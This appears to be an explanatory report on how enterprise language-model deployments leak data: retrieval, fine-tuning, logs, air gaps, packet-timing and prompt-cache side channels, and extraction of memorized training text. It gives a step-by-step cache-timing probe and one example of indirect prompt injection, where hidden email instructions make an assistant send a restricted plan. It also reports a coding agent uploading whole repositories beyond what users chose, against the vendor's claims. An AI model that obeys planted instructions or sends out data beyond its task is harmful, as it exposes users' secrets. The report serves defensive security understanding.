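# How deployed language models leak data: training, retrieval and user access

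## What a deployed language model consists of, and who can reach its data

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it by running a vast body of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Many companies and government agencies now connect such a model to their own files so that employees can ask questions and get answers drawn from contracts, reports, email or personnel records. Only some of those files are open to all staff. A leak happens when the system shows restricted content to someone who has no right to see it, whether an outsider or another employee.

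A deployed system has several components besides the model, and nearly all of them can leak information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists, among the privacy risks of business assistants, memorized training data, leaks through document retrieval, prompt logs, and leaks between customers of a shared service. Following a single question through a system helps show where each risk arises.

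### One question, from sign-in to log

Suppose Amira, an analyst who works on Iraq, asks her office's assistant to summarise the newest report on the country. Microsoft publishes the route such a request takes through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and its other office programs. Other products differ in the details, but this route is a guide to the general case.

Amira signs in first, perhaps with a second proof of identity such as a code on her phone. Every later decision about what she may see depends on this step. If a colleague sits down at her unlocked computer, the system treats the colleague as Amira.

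The application she types into then passes her question to a coordinating program, which Microsoft calls the orchestrator. This program, which is separate from the model, fetches documents, runs safety checks and records the exchange. To fetch documents, it needs a retrieval index, a searchable catalogue of what the organisation holds. Many indexes store each passage as a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for "warships" can also find a passage about frigates. Copilot searches a user's email, chats and documents through a Microsoft service named Graph, and Microsoft says the search covers only what the signed-in user already has permission to access.

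The retrieved passages go into the context, which is the text the model receives for this request. The context also includes Amira's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, compares the context to "working memory" and contrasts it with the large body of text used in training. The model computes its answer only from the context and the weights. If the Iraq report is in neither, the model can generate a guess at its contents but cannot reproduce them.

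When a chatbot seems to remember what a user typed ten minutes ago, the application has usually kept a transcript and sent it to the model again. Anthropic describes its main developer interface as stateless, meaning that the application sends the full conversation with every request. An optional beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead. The stored thread expires five minutes after the last request, and the servers delete it within an hour of its last use. Because a transcript is an ordinary stored record, someone tracing a leak can check where it is kept and who can open it.

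The orchestrator passes the answer back to Amira's screen, but copies of the exchange remain. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat, a related product that searches the web but does not search the organisation's files on its own, logs both the prompt and the response before the user sees the response. Microsoft 365 Copilot also saves the exchange in Amira's chat history. She can delete that history, and administrators can view and manage the stored data. Administrators can also set a retention policy that keeps a copy of conversations after users delete them, so that investigators can search them later.

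If Amira uploads a document during the chat, it goes into a folder in her online storage. If the answer links to a source file, the system can preserve the version it used even after somebody edits or deletes the original, as Microsoft explains in its account of auditing. A question about a report may therefore produce a log entry, a saved conversation and a preserved copy of the report. These records are worth keeping because nobody could reconstruct a leak without them, but some people who can read the log may not have permission to read the report.

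### Training and retrieval

The Iraq report can get into Amira's answer through the model's context or its weights, and these two routes affect secrecy very differently.

Retrieval supplies information through the context and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When Amira asks, the orchestrator looks up the report and the model generates an answer from it. When Boris, who works on China, asks something a minute later, his request starts with its own context. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, after *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a language model to an index of Wikipedia. The paper showed that swapping the index for a newer one could update the system's information without retraining. It also pointed out that people can inspect the passages a model has drawn on.

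An organisation can teach an existing model about its own affairs by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection of private documents. Fine-tuning changes the weights for everyone who uses the model. If the collection included the Iraq report, Boris may now be able to get some of its contents from the model. This happens without a lookup, so there is no point at which a program can check whether Boris is allowed to read the report.

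Information is also easier to withdraw from a retrieval index than from a model's weights. An administrator can delete the report from the index or change who can read it, but the weights contain no separate entry for the report that could be deleted. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes knowledge held in weights as expensive to update and hard to trace to its source. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats the context as short-lived and ranks fine-tuned weights among the most persistent and hardest-to-audit forms of memory.

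Organizations train models on confidential data mostly because it works. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, argues that fine-tuning builds specialist knowledge into a model more effectively than retrieval does. Fine-tuning also shortens the context that each request needs, which makes requests cheaper. The paper treats retrieval as a complement to fine-tuned models, not a replacement. It also warns that fine-tuning on the files of several departments at once "flattens internal data silos". A model might repeat a confidential pay policy word for word because of memorization, which means that its weights encode a particular training text. It might also paraphrase the policy, which does the same damage and is harder to spot.

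*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), a *Fortune* report, covers companies that set up language models for secret government work. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German that a system given too little information can't do its job, but if you "feed it enough, it knows too much." The companies mostly respond by keeping secrets out of training and supplying them through retrieval.

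That separation ends if retrieved text is used in later training, which can happen through ordinary use. German notes that documents uploaded to a commercial chatbot could end up in a future training run, or in a temporary cache that the provider can see. Microsoft states that prompts and responses in Copilot Chat do not train the underlying models. Researchers are also deliberately turning retrieval into training. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model receives retrieved evidence and acts as a teacher, while a second copy receives the question without the evidence. A small add-on memory is trained until the second copy's predictions resemble the teacher's. The system can then use the evidence without retrieving it again.

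This method leaves the main model's weights fixed and is meant to save storage and computing costs, not to deal with secrets. Applied to an office's restricted files, though, it would move their contents from an index, where a program can check each reader's access, into trained parameters that work the same way for every user. An organisation that relies on "we only use retrieval" would want to know about such an upgrade before it is installed.

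### Leaving the organisation and reaching the wrong colleague

People who ask whether an assistant is secure often don't distinguish between data leaving the organisation and data reaching the wrong person inside it. Preventing one does very little to prevent the other, and Meta had a failure of each kind in 2026.

In October, data leaked through shared links to conversations with Muse, Meta's AI agent. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, reported that researchers had opened 6,800 of these conversations, which included internal company documents. The researchers found the links in passive DNS records, which are archives of past lookups of internet addresses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links*. The data came from saved conversations that anyone with the link could read, so the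 leak did not require a model to reproduce anything from its training.

*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes a March incident in which an internal agent responded to a routine query with faulty guidance. An engineer acted on it, and a large volume of company and user data became visible to employees who would not normally have had access. The incident lasted about two hours. Meta said the data did not leak outside the company, which is reassuring but does not address the exposure to employees.

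Training data can reach the wrong colleagues before a model has learned anything from it. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Meta gathered data from employees' laptops to train AI and left it accessible to anyone inside the company. The data apparently included keystrokes and screen contents. A spokesperson said there was no indication that employees had improperly accessed it. Still, the case shows that stored training data is another part of a deployment that has to be guarded.

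Some designs routinely send a little data out. When Copilot Chat needs the web, it sends a short query to the Bing search engine, which runs outside the boundary of Microsoft's office services. In Microsoft's example, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company named Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances. Copilot Chat sends the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", with no user or organisation attached. Bing receives the target's name but not the plan to acquire it, which may be acceptable for some secrets and not for others.

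### Compartments and access control lists

Intelligence agencies were restricting which secrets each employee could read long before language models existed. They classify secrets by level, such as secret and top secret, and clear each employee up to a certain level. They also divide secrets into compartments, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines as non-hierarchical groupings that control access more finely than levels alone can. Access to a compartment depends on *need-to-know*, which NIST describes as a determination that the recipient requires specific information to perform an official task. Two analysts with the same clearance may therefore be unable to read each other's files.

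Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, who now runs a company that prepares documents for AI systems, described to German an analyst who works on Iraq. In the agency's view, that analyst has "no business reading reports from covert assets on Chinese military technology". Covert assets are secret human sources, who are safer when fewer people can find out their names. Raymond said "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst has an assistant that knows all the agency's secrets, because the Iraq analyst could then ask for the names of the sources in some part of Asia.

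The remedy in German's report is to restrict both the documents an assistant can search and the data its model is trained on. The Iraq analyst's assistant searches a library that holds only documents related to her work, and its model has no classified China reports in its training data. Both restrictions are necessary, because limiting the library does not protect a secret that is already in the model's weights.

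Office software controls who can read a document with an access control list, or ACL. The plainest definition in NIST's *access control list* entry is a list of entities authorised to use a resource, together with their access rights. Here the resource is the document. Bhatt and colleagues note that an entity may be one person or a group, such as a mailing list. Groups save a lot of work, because an administrator can enter "Iraq desk" once and anyone who joins the desk can then read the file.

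An ACL applies to a document, however, and not to information copied out of it. If Carla pastes a paragraph from a restricted report into an email, anyone who can read the email can read that paragraph, even if they can't open the report. Some products try to carry the restriction over. When Copilot creates new content from files with sensitivity labels, for instance, the new content inherits the highest-priority label and its protection settings, but a paragraph that Carla retypes from memory doesn't inherit either.

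### Amira, Boris and Carla

A small invented office illustrates most of what can go wrong. Amira works on Iraq, Boris works on China, and Carla heads both desks. All three use the same assistant, and the office has four documents with the following permissions.

| Document | Amira (Iraq) | Boris (China) | Carla (head of both desks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handbook | May read | May read | May read |
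| Iraq report | May read | No access | May read |
| China source report | No access | May read | May read |
| Restructuring plan | No access | No access | May read |

The two intelligence reports sit in separate compartments. The restructuring plan is a more everyday secret that any employer might have. It is based on a file in a comic sketch from December 2026, which John (2026) recounts in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. In the sketch, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for the coming quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells tools for policing AI agents, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access.

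Boris's name is not on the plan's ACL. It could reach him all the same:

- The office fine-tunes its model on a collection that includes the plan, and Boris prompts the model until it reproduces some of the text.
- The retrieval program searches under a service account, an identity of its own with wider access than Boris has, and places a passage from the plan in his context.
- Carla narrows the plan's permissions, but the index goes on using an older and looser copy of them.
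- Somebody saves the plan in a folder that the whole staff can open, and the assistant finds it there for Boris.
- Carla asks the assistant to draft a reply to Boris, and the draft borrows from the plan because Carla may read it.
- Boris sends Carla an email with hidden instructions, and her assistant follows them and includes the plan in what it sends back (an indirect prompt injection).
- The assistant stores notes from Carla's conversations in a memory that the whole office shares, and uses them to answer Boris.
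- Boris opens a log or a saved conversation in which Carla discussed the plan.

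## What cutting off the network prevents and what it does not

All eight routes by which Boris could receive the restructuring plan would stay open if the office moved its assistant onto a sealed network, because none of them requires an outside connection. The move would reduce how much outsiders can see, starting with the company that supplies the model.

### Five degrees of isolation

Organisations run language models in roughly five ways, which the table lists from the least isolated to the most.

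| Arrangement | Outsiders who can read prompts and answers | What holds them back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public chatbot | The provider, which may keep conversations and train on them | Terms of service and the user's own settings |
| Business service with a promise not to keep data | The provider, while its computers process the request | A contract |
| Private cloud | The cloud company, if its staff misuse their control of the machines | A contract, plus technical barriers |
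| The organisation's own servers | Nobody, unless software on the servers sends data out | Possession of the machines, plus rules on network traffic |
| Air-gapped network | Nobody, without physical access or an insider's help | Physical separation |

The industry calls the promise in the second row *zero data retention*. The provider agrees not to keep prompts or answers after handling a request. It still receives the prompts, and in an ordinary deployment its computers need readable text to produce an answer. A private cloud, in which an organisation reserves part of a cloud company's machines for itself, can keep data from the model's developer, but the cloud company still controls the hardware.

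A company that runs a model on its own servers often still has connections to outside systems. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) lists some that teams forget about: a safety classifier on somebody else's computers, a second model that grades answers over the network, monitoring software that sends data to its maker, and an online store that supplies the weights. The first two work only if they receive the text of a prompt or an answer, so a company can own every machine its model runs on and still send its prompts to a supplier.

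An air gap removes those connections. NIST defines it as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only manually, a definition the software vendor Shakudo repeats in a guide to offline deployment. People have to carry in new documents and model updates, perhaps on a drive, and may carry results out.

### What a provider receives and keeps

ThinkTech's *AI Data Leakage* reports that in 2023 Samsung employees pasted semiconductor source code and internal meeting notes into ChatGPT, which logged the text as part of its normal operation. Samsung then banned outside AI tools. Wavestone's *Leaking Minds* points out that Samsung had no concrete evidence that OpenAI had used the data, but Samsung had lost control of its code once the text reached OpenAI.

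The Samsung employees chose what to paste, but in July 2026 programmers learned that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been sending out material that nobody had selected. The tool runs on the programmer's own computer and uses a model on xAI's servers. An independent researcher routed all of its traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it, as described in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026).

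The test used a code repository, which is a project folder with the history of its changes. The researcher planted a file containing a unique marker, then told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files. Grok Build uploaded the whole repository anyway. The captured upload was enough for cereblab to rebuild the project, including the marker and the full history. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the history can hold passwords that programmers have since removed from the current files.

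To measure how much Grok Build uploaded, cereblab filled a repository with 12 GB of random data. By the time the recording stopped, 5.1 GiB had gone to xAI's storage, while the channel that carries text to the model had moved 192 KB. Almost none of the data that left the machine had to do with answering the user. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* reported that xAI had advertised the tool with the words "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session".

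The settings gave users less protection than they appeared to. Turning off "Improve the model" did not stop the upload, because that setting applies to training. xAI pointed users to a privacy command, but cereblab tested it and found that it controls what xAI keeps, not what the tool sends. The uploads stopped on 13 July, when xAI changed a setting on its own servers. The Hacker News reported that six retests of the same version of the program then produced no uploads. Customers had not installed or changed anything, so their protection depended on a setting that xAI controlled.

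xAI's defence was that it had respected the choice of anyone who disabled data upload. Its statement, which Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes, also said that retention had been on by default in the early beta for users without a zero-retention arrangement. The company said it kept no code from customers who had one, according to CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report. The captures don't contradict that, since cereblab used an ordinary consumer login. Nor did cereblab show that xAI had trained on any of the code. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded, but CBINEWS noted that nobody outside could confirm the deletion.

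In cereblab's comparison, two other coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did not upload any repository, though both send the files they open to their makers' servers. An organisation that can't accept that has to run the model itself. xAI has since published Grok Build's source code and says people can use the tool with a model running on their own machines.

### Reading encrypted traffic

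Messages between the user and the provider cross networks that belong to other companies. Encryption stops those companies from reading the messages, but it does not hide how long each one is. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each word or piece of a word as soon as the model produces it, and encryption adds a fixed amount to the length of each piece. Anyone who can record the traffic can therefore see the size of each piece and the time between pieces.

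McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in the Microsoft study *Whisper Leak*, tested whether packet sizes and timing are enough to tell what someone is asking about. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. They kept a fifth of the versions out of the training data to test the classifiers on new wordings.

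The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, where 100% means perfect sorting. Google's and Amazon's models leaked much less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

A high score does not guarantee a usable surveillance tool, because almost nobody on a real network is asking about money laundering. Suppose an internet provider carries a million conversations, about 100 of them on that topic. McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models, an observer could identify between 5 and 20 of those 100 without any false alarms.

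That projection extrapolates far from a small test. For several models, precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm among roughly 2,300 test questions would produce exactly that drop. A test of that size would probably miss a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught 20 of the 100 target conversations would also flag about 100 conversations on other topics. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. They also found that the classifiers kept improving with more data, so an observer who collected more might do better than they did.

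Providers have three partial fixes: adding random padding to each piece of text, sending several pieces together, and mixing in fake packets. On versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect, each fix lowered the attack's score of about 98% by only 3.5 to 4.8 points. For most of the other models tested, sending at least five pieces together removed most of the risk. Fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and some never replied.

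If prompts never leave the building, an internet provider has nothing to record. But a technician who can record traffic on the office's own network could still try the method on Carla's conversations, and she would have no more warning than a customer of a public service.

### The case for an air gap

In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend air-gapped models for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. The Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator sponsored the report. The abstract's objections to cloud models are exposure of training data, prompt injection, hidden biases that could sway decisions, and providers with "complete visibility into client queries". The abstract also cites the Samsung leak and European data protection law.

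The strongest argument for an air-gapped network is that the provider never receives the query, so nobody has to rely on a retention promise or wonder what a background upload contains. After Grok Build, this concern is hard to dismiss as excessive caution.

Samsung is a less convincing example of the need for an air gap. Its employees chose to use a public chatbot, and an air-gapped model would not have stopped them if their desks still had internet access. It might have given them less reason to use the chatbot, but Samsung addressed the leak by banning such tools. Laws about where data may travel don't necessarily require an air gap either, since ordinary servers in the right country may satisfy them.

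Cutting off the network does not remove the remaining two dangers, because they come from the model and its documents. A file with hidden instructions can still mislead an assistant on a sealed network, although the assistant has fewer ways to send anything out. Biases are part of the weights, so copying the weights onto an isolated machine copies the biases too. However, the isolated copy stays the same, so an organisation can test it for as long as it likes.

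Viggh and Tsagaratos conclude that control over AI processes lets organisations "ensure information safety". This is true of safety from outsiders, and the dangers in their abstract come mainly from providers, foreign entities and attackers. An office worried about an employee reading the restructuring plan would get very little protection for its money.

### Commercial models on classified networks

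The US military runs commercial models at several degrees of isolation. It sorts cloud systems by Impact Level, a rating of how sensitive the data in them may be. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, launched in December 2025 at Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was added to the tools for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing.

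Classified data requires Level 6, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive information. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to bring models and computing to both levels. When the Pentagon announced the agreements, it was unclear which of the companies were already authorised to operate at those levels.

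Anthropic was not among them, although its Claude models had been the first from GenAI.mil's original partners to run on classified networks, through the data company Palantir. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that as of September officials expected to finish moving classified work to other suppliers by October.

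These classified networks are cloud environments rather than single isolated computers. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, includes classified clouds among the designs that make isolation "a control objective rather than a fixed condition", meaning that people have to maintain it. The network's edge keeps out the public internet but does not separate the compartments inside the network. The Pentagon has also planned to train models on classified data, which goes further than running a finished model on these networks.

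Secrets also pass through less protected systems before they reach an air-gapped network. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that classified weapons systems on air-gapped networks at the US nuclear weapons laboratories are "not immune to cyberattacks". The unclassified research systems around them are more exposed. Training pipelines and data preparation often run in less restricted spaces, so an intruder looking for a company's AI technology could also find hints about weapons work.

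### A faster reply can reveal someone else's prompt

When several people share a model, a time-saving technique called *prompt caching* can leak information between them. A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first word. For each piece of text, it computes a set of intermediate numbers that depend only on that piece and the text before it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore produce the same numbers for that opening, so a server can store them the first time and reuse them the second. This saves enough computation that OpenAI has charged 90% less for the reused part of a prompt.

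The reuse also makes the first word of the reply arrive sooner, and anyone with a clock can measure that. In the office, the attack would go like this:

1. Carla pastes a long document into the assistant, and the server stores the numbers for it.
2. Boris sends some random text of about the same length and times the reply. Nobody has sent that text before, so this tells him what a slow reply looks like.
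3. Boris sends a prompt that opens exactly as he suspects Carla's did. If the reply starts noticeably sooner, somebody has probably sent that opening recently.

Boris never sees Carla's text. He needs to know the opening already, perhaps from a draft somebody left on a printer, and he learns only that somebody else has been working with it. If the text is a plan to close the China desk, he might want to know just that.

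In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted this procedure to test 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters and collected 250 timings with a repeated opening and 250 without. They counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tries. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers, so a stranger at another company could have run the test on Carla. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues warned them.

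Those changes mostly addressed the risk from strangers. In the same tests, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared a cache within each customer organisation but not beyond it, as both companies' documentation stated. Gu and colleagues called the remaining risk slight and gave the example of a chief executive who knows things that other employees should not. Carla is in that position. An isolated network does not protect her from this risk, because everyone on it belongs to the same organisation. If the server kept one cache for the whole office, Boris could try all three steps.

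He would have trouble getting further. Accuracy held up for prompts of about 1,000 pieces or more but fell to chance as they got shorter, so he couldn't check whether Carla had typed a particular ten-word question. Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown prompts one piece at a time and could not make it work. One wrong guess makes the later ones useless, and each guess goes into the cache, so a second try may be fast only because of the first. Other researchers had managed it in a simulation with no network delay to blur the timings, but they needed more than 200 measurements for each piece and had to clear the cache between attempts. A small office with its model in the next room would have less network delay than a public service, but the other obstacles would remain.

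Fahey (2026) later found, in *CacheProbe*, that an intermediary can undo a provider's separation of its customers. Fahey tested OpenRouter, a service that passes its users' requests to many model providers. OpenRouter normally uses its own account with each provider, so all its users look like one customer to the provider. Fahey ran the timing test on Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI in late 2025, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker.

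All three providers reused one account's cached text for the other to some degree when the accounts connected through OpenRouter, but none did when they connected directly. Groq reports how much of each prompt came from its cache, so the test there didn't need timing, and every one of the attacker's test prompts matched the victim's. At OpenAI, 4.8% matched. The evidence at Fireworks came only from timing but was very strong. The sharing disappeared when each user supplied a separate account with the provider. Fahey warns that attackers might reconstruct whole prompts this way, but the experiment tested only for matching openings, and Gu and colleagues' failure to extract prompts is still the better guide to how hard that would be.

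Office assistants often use one cache for all users. If the orchestrator calls the model through a single service account, the model server can't tell one user from another. The most reliable fix is to give every user a separate cache, which requires the orchestrator to tell the server who is asking. An organisation could also give each compartment its own cache. Slowing down the fast replies would hide the timing difference, but this doesn't help if the server also reports how much text it reused.

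### Saved chats, memory and logs

Boris can read the text of a saved conversation, whereas he can get only a yes or no from a cache. On 20 March 2023, a bug in a software library that ChatGPT relied on showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed some paying subscribers' names and partial card numbers. The problem lasted about nine hours, according to GDPRLocal's *AI Data Breach Risks, Cases, and Prevention*. The fault was in the software around the model, and on a sealed network it would have shown the titles to colleagues instead of strangers. A title such as "Severance terms for the China desk" could do harm even if nobody saw the chat itself.

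Many assistants also save short notes from conversations for later use. If Carla mentions that she plans to merge the two desks, the assistant might store that as a fact about the office. If the application files its notes by office rather than by person, the note can turn up in Boris's context when he asks for help with his goals. Deleting the restructuring plan wouldn't delete the note, which is a separate record and has no access control list unless somebody designed one for it. A safer design files each note under the person it came from and checks permissions again before using it in anyone else's request.

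Isolation changes who can read the logs. With an outside service, the people who can read Carla's prompts are mostly strangers at the provider, who have little interest in who keeps their job in her office. If the office runs its own model, its own technicians can read them, and one of those technicians may be on Carla's list. Bringing the logs in-house is usually an improvement for state secrets or source code, but it may be worse for a restructuring plan unless the office limits who can open the logs and records each time somebody does.

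### People carrying answers out

Authorised users can still carry information out of an isolated system by printing an answer, photographing the screen or remembering what they read. People could do this before language models, but a good assistant makes it quicker. Someone who would once have had to copy twenty reports can now ask for a one-page summary of all of them.

When a network is connected to the internet, people can expose data by accident. A second Grok Build problem, in November 2026, involved small applications that users had made with the tool and published on the web. The security company Claroc tested 43,551 addresses and found 37,571 applications online, of which 35,578 opened without a login, according to *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators, but Claroc estimated that between 650 and 800 contained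 private data, including patients' test results and employees' passwords.

Twenty-four of the exposed applications came from employees of Grok's developer and its sister company X. They included a confidential training plan for new sales staff and a sales map covering 594 customer accounts. Claroc said that when it published an application from a test account, the option to let anyone with the link open it was already selected. The developer replied that applications stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts default to "only me". It took down the 24 applications after Claroc reported them.

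## How training data can be recovered from a model's weights

If the office has fine-tuned its assistant on the restructuring plan, Boris may be able to prompt the model until it reproduces some of the text, without needing a log, link or saved chat. His chances depend on how the office trained the model, how often the text appeared in the training set and how much of the surrounding text he already has.

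### Why training to predict text can store it

At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next slightly more probable.

Most adjustments to a model's weights during training improve its predictions for many passages at once. A model trained on enough English assigns a high probability to "of" after "in spite" without having to store any particular document. But suppose an email contains the line "Call Carla on 555-0142". No rule of English predicts the last four digits. Training can improve the prediction only by making those digits more probable after those words, and enough adjustments of this kind amount to storing the number. Training stores private numbers and useful facts, such as the date of a treaty, in the same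 way, because general rules can't predict either.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues say in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026) that a model has memorized a training text when it assigns that text unusually high probability. The text is extracted only when someone prompts the model and it outputs the text, so a model can memorize passages that nobody could extract in practice. Researchers usually test for extraction by taking 100 tokens of training text, giving the model the first 50, and checking whether it produces the other 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

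### The probability of getting a passage back

The chance that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. For a passage of 50 tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token after the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second correct token once the first is in place, and so on. If Boris sends the same prompt n times, his chance of getting the passage at least once is:

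1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to every correct token, P is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and seven tries give Boris a 95% chance of seeing the passage. If each token has a probability of 0.90 instead, P falls to about 0.5%, and he needs about 580 tries for the same chance. He could quickly make seven tries by hand, but 580 would probably require a script and would look odd in the log.

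One token may account for most of the difficulty of extracting a real passage. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one, say the month in which a desk closes, has a probability of 0.01, then P, the probability of generating all 50, is about 0.6%. If Boris has heard the month from somebody, he can put it in his prompt and ask for the text that follows.

These figures assume that the program picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Many programs have a *greedy* setting, which always takes the most probable token. A token with a probability of 0.90 must be the most probable, so the greedy setting would reproduce either of the first two passages on the first try. An office that uses this setting to make its assistant's answers consistent may also make memorized text easier to extract.

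### Phone numbers from the Enron emails

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. Their training set had 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 target emails that each contained a phone number. Half of the targets appeared once. The rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 targets for each count. Training went through the whole set three times.

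To attack the trained models, the researchers entered the text that came just before each phone number and let the model continue it with greedy decoding. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model produced the exact digits. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in the training data, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B reproduced 44.8%. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

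The attacker in this experiment already has the text of the email up to the number. A stranger is unlikely to have that text, but a colleague like Boris might have been copied on the start of a thread, have an early draft of the plan, or know the standard wording of the office's forms. He doesn't need a whole document either. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that success rose sharply as the preceding text grew from 25 to 50 tokens, and usually only a little after that.

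The Enron emails have been public since the early 2000s, so either model's original training data may have included some of them. The results don't show how many numbers an attacker could get from the models before fine-tuning, so the rates for numbers that appeared once may overstate the effect of fine-tuning.

Earlier training can't easily explain the effect of repetition, though. If the models had already memorized the numbers, putting five copies in the fine-tuning set instead of one shouldn't have mattered much, but Llama's leakage rate rose by 40 percentage points and Qwen's by about 50. Unless the groups of numbers differed in some other way, fine-tuning caused at least that much of the leakage at five copies.

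Many of the answers are wrong, but an attacker can use the model's own probabilities to help judge which to believe. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the model gave a correct number a higher probability than an incorrect one about 91% of the time. An ordinary chat window doesn't display these probabilities, but a programming interface may.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

The Enron experiment used *low-rank fine-tuning*, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Many organisations use it because it is cheap. Wang and Li (2025) concluded in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* that LoRA "significantly reduces memorization risks" compared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI's older GPT-2 family on scientific papers and generated 1,000 samples from each. After low-rank fine-tuning, plagiarism-detection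 software found almost no copying, even when each text appeared 20 times in the training data.

Low-rank fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference, because the two experiments used nearly the same settings. Both used a rank of 16, which sets the number of added weights, and the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Wang and Li even went through their data ten times instead of three. They used older models and trained fewer parts of them, which may have helped.

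The attacks were very different, however. Wang and Li gave the model only a start-of-text marker, let it write freely, and checked whether the output resembled the training papers. This measures how often a model produces training text without a specific prompt. A phone number that the model produces only after the right email would almost never appear in 1,000 such samples. Full fine-tuning leaked heavily under the same weak attack, so the low-rank method does seem to reduce this kind of leakage. But the test shows an office little about whether a colleague who has half of the document could use the model to recover the rest, and Wang and Li warn that stronger attacks might do better.

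Szep and colleagues, by contrast, call repetition a "poor predictor" of memorization. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital and compared how often each name appeared in the records with how often the models produced it in tests. The number of appearances explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models produced a name.

Unlike the model in the Enron experiment, their models learned to write follow-up plans from patients' records, and the names appeared only in the records. Training therefore did not directly teach the models to produce names, whereas a model trained to continue emails has to predict every digit of a phone number. Names in document headers were among the most frequent text, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

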